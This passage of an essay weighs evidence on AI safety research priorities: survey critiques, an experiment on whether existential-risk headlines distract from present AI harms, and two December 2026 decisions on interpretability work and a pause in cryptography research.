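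Critics raised this selection problem. One objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, had given them essays promoting work on AI-enabled dictatorship, and had then reported that they agreed about it. An organiser replied that attendees had voted several of those essays up the reading list, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. The reply makes it less likely that the essays produced the result, but it doesn't show that the guests were representative of AI safety researchers, let alone AI researchers in general.

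The question was also ambiguous about whether the total budget was fixed. Some respondents may have assumed it could grow and wanted more for nearly everything. Others may have assumed that any increase required a cut elsewhere, and some of them might have chosen "less" for misaligned AI only because it was the largest item available to cut. A better question would give everyone the same fixed sum and show how much each problem already receives.

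Most respondents didn't prioritise extra resources for technical research either. Each could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, efforts to influence companies, and relations between China and the United States led the list. Technical AI safety research came tenth out of 14, with 15% of respondents choosing it. Respondents were choosing where to add resources, so those who didn't choose technical research may still consider it important.

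The attendees broadly agreed in their essays that the field was short of talented people rather than money. If so, the XPT's questions about $10,000 and 100 researchers should have different answers, because extra money does little for a field that can't find enough people to hire, unless it pays for training.

### What AI researchers want

Researchers outside the safety community also want more safety research, but many seem to doubt that its hardest part is the best thing to work on now. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents in 2022 and 70% in 2023 wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

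In 2023, the organisers gave respondents examples of safety research, and half the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI systems. The extra example made no difference to the answers. This is a weak test, since it changed only one example, but it suggests that support for safety research doesn't depend on excluding present-day harms from the definition.

In the same survey, just over half of the respondents considered the alignment problem at least very important, but 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who thought it much harder. The difficulty may be why respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Some may also have expected it to become easier to study once more advanced systems existed.

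A funder would learn more from asking experts about particular lines of research, as the 2025 *Expert Survey* did for AI reliability and security. Their answers would bear more directly on what to fund than a list of dangers or general support for more safety research.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics think talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to this view, cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. The editorial called for serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them.

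In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the claim that concerns public attention. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, about 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Participants in three groups saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

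Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed these ratings compared with the control group's.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
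| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential threats. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the other three ratings should have fallen. Only the impact rating fell, in the second experiment, and that result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the final and largest experiment, the impact rating rose slightly, but the increase could easily be chance. The increases in the other ratings of immediate harm weren't reliable either. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

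People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange, since an immediate harm could be a biased hiring decision and an existential one could be the end of humanity. It suggests that a scale from 1 to 10 is too short to express the difference.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about research priorities. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a funder can't give the same money to two projects. The participants were members of the public who read headlines once, while the critics are also concerned about how years of coverage influence governments, universities and donors.

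AI researchers, too, can worry about both kinds of harm. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. At least 59% must therefore have thought this about both.

To find out whether work on catastrophic risk takes money from work on present harms, researchers would have to follow budgets. They could compare funders' grants for work on bias or privacy before and after those funders became interested in catastrophic risk, and look at similar funders whose priorities did not change. If grants fell only among the funders that became interested, that would support the critics. Spending on present harms might not fall at all if new donors paid for the work on catastrophe. Some projects would be hard to classify,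 because a method for detecting when an AI system gives false answers could help with both misinformation and loss of control.

### Two decisions in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, shifted its focus from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives tractability as a main reason. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard, while the team has made good progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitoring its models in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

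The team could have changed course without revising its estimate of how dangerous AI is, because it had learned which methods were working.

The 18-month limit adds a judgement about time. Suppose a slower project would do twice as much good as a faster one, but only if it finishes before the most dangerous systems arrive. Its expected value is 1.2 times that of the faster project if it has a 60% chance of finishing in time, but only 0.8 times if the chance is 40%. Two teams with the same skills could therefore choose differently just because one expects dangerous systems sooner.

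The other decision was whether a line of research should go ahead at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. According to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026), the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team in contact with the agency.

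In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies reported that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

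The strength of this argument depends on how soon others would make the same discovery. If attackers would find a weakness within a year anyway, a one-year pause does little to prevent the attack, and defenders lose a year they could have spent developing a replacement. If nobody else would find it for ten years, restricting the work could keep attackers from learning the method while engineers replace the vulnerable systems.
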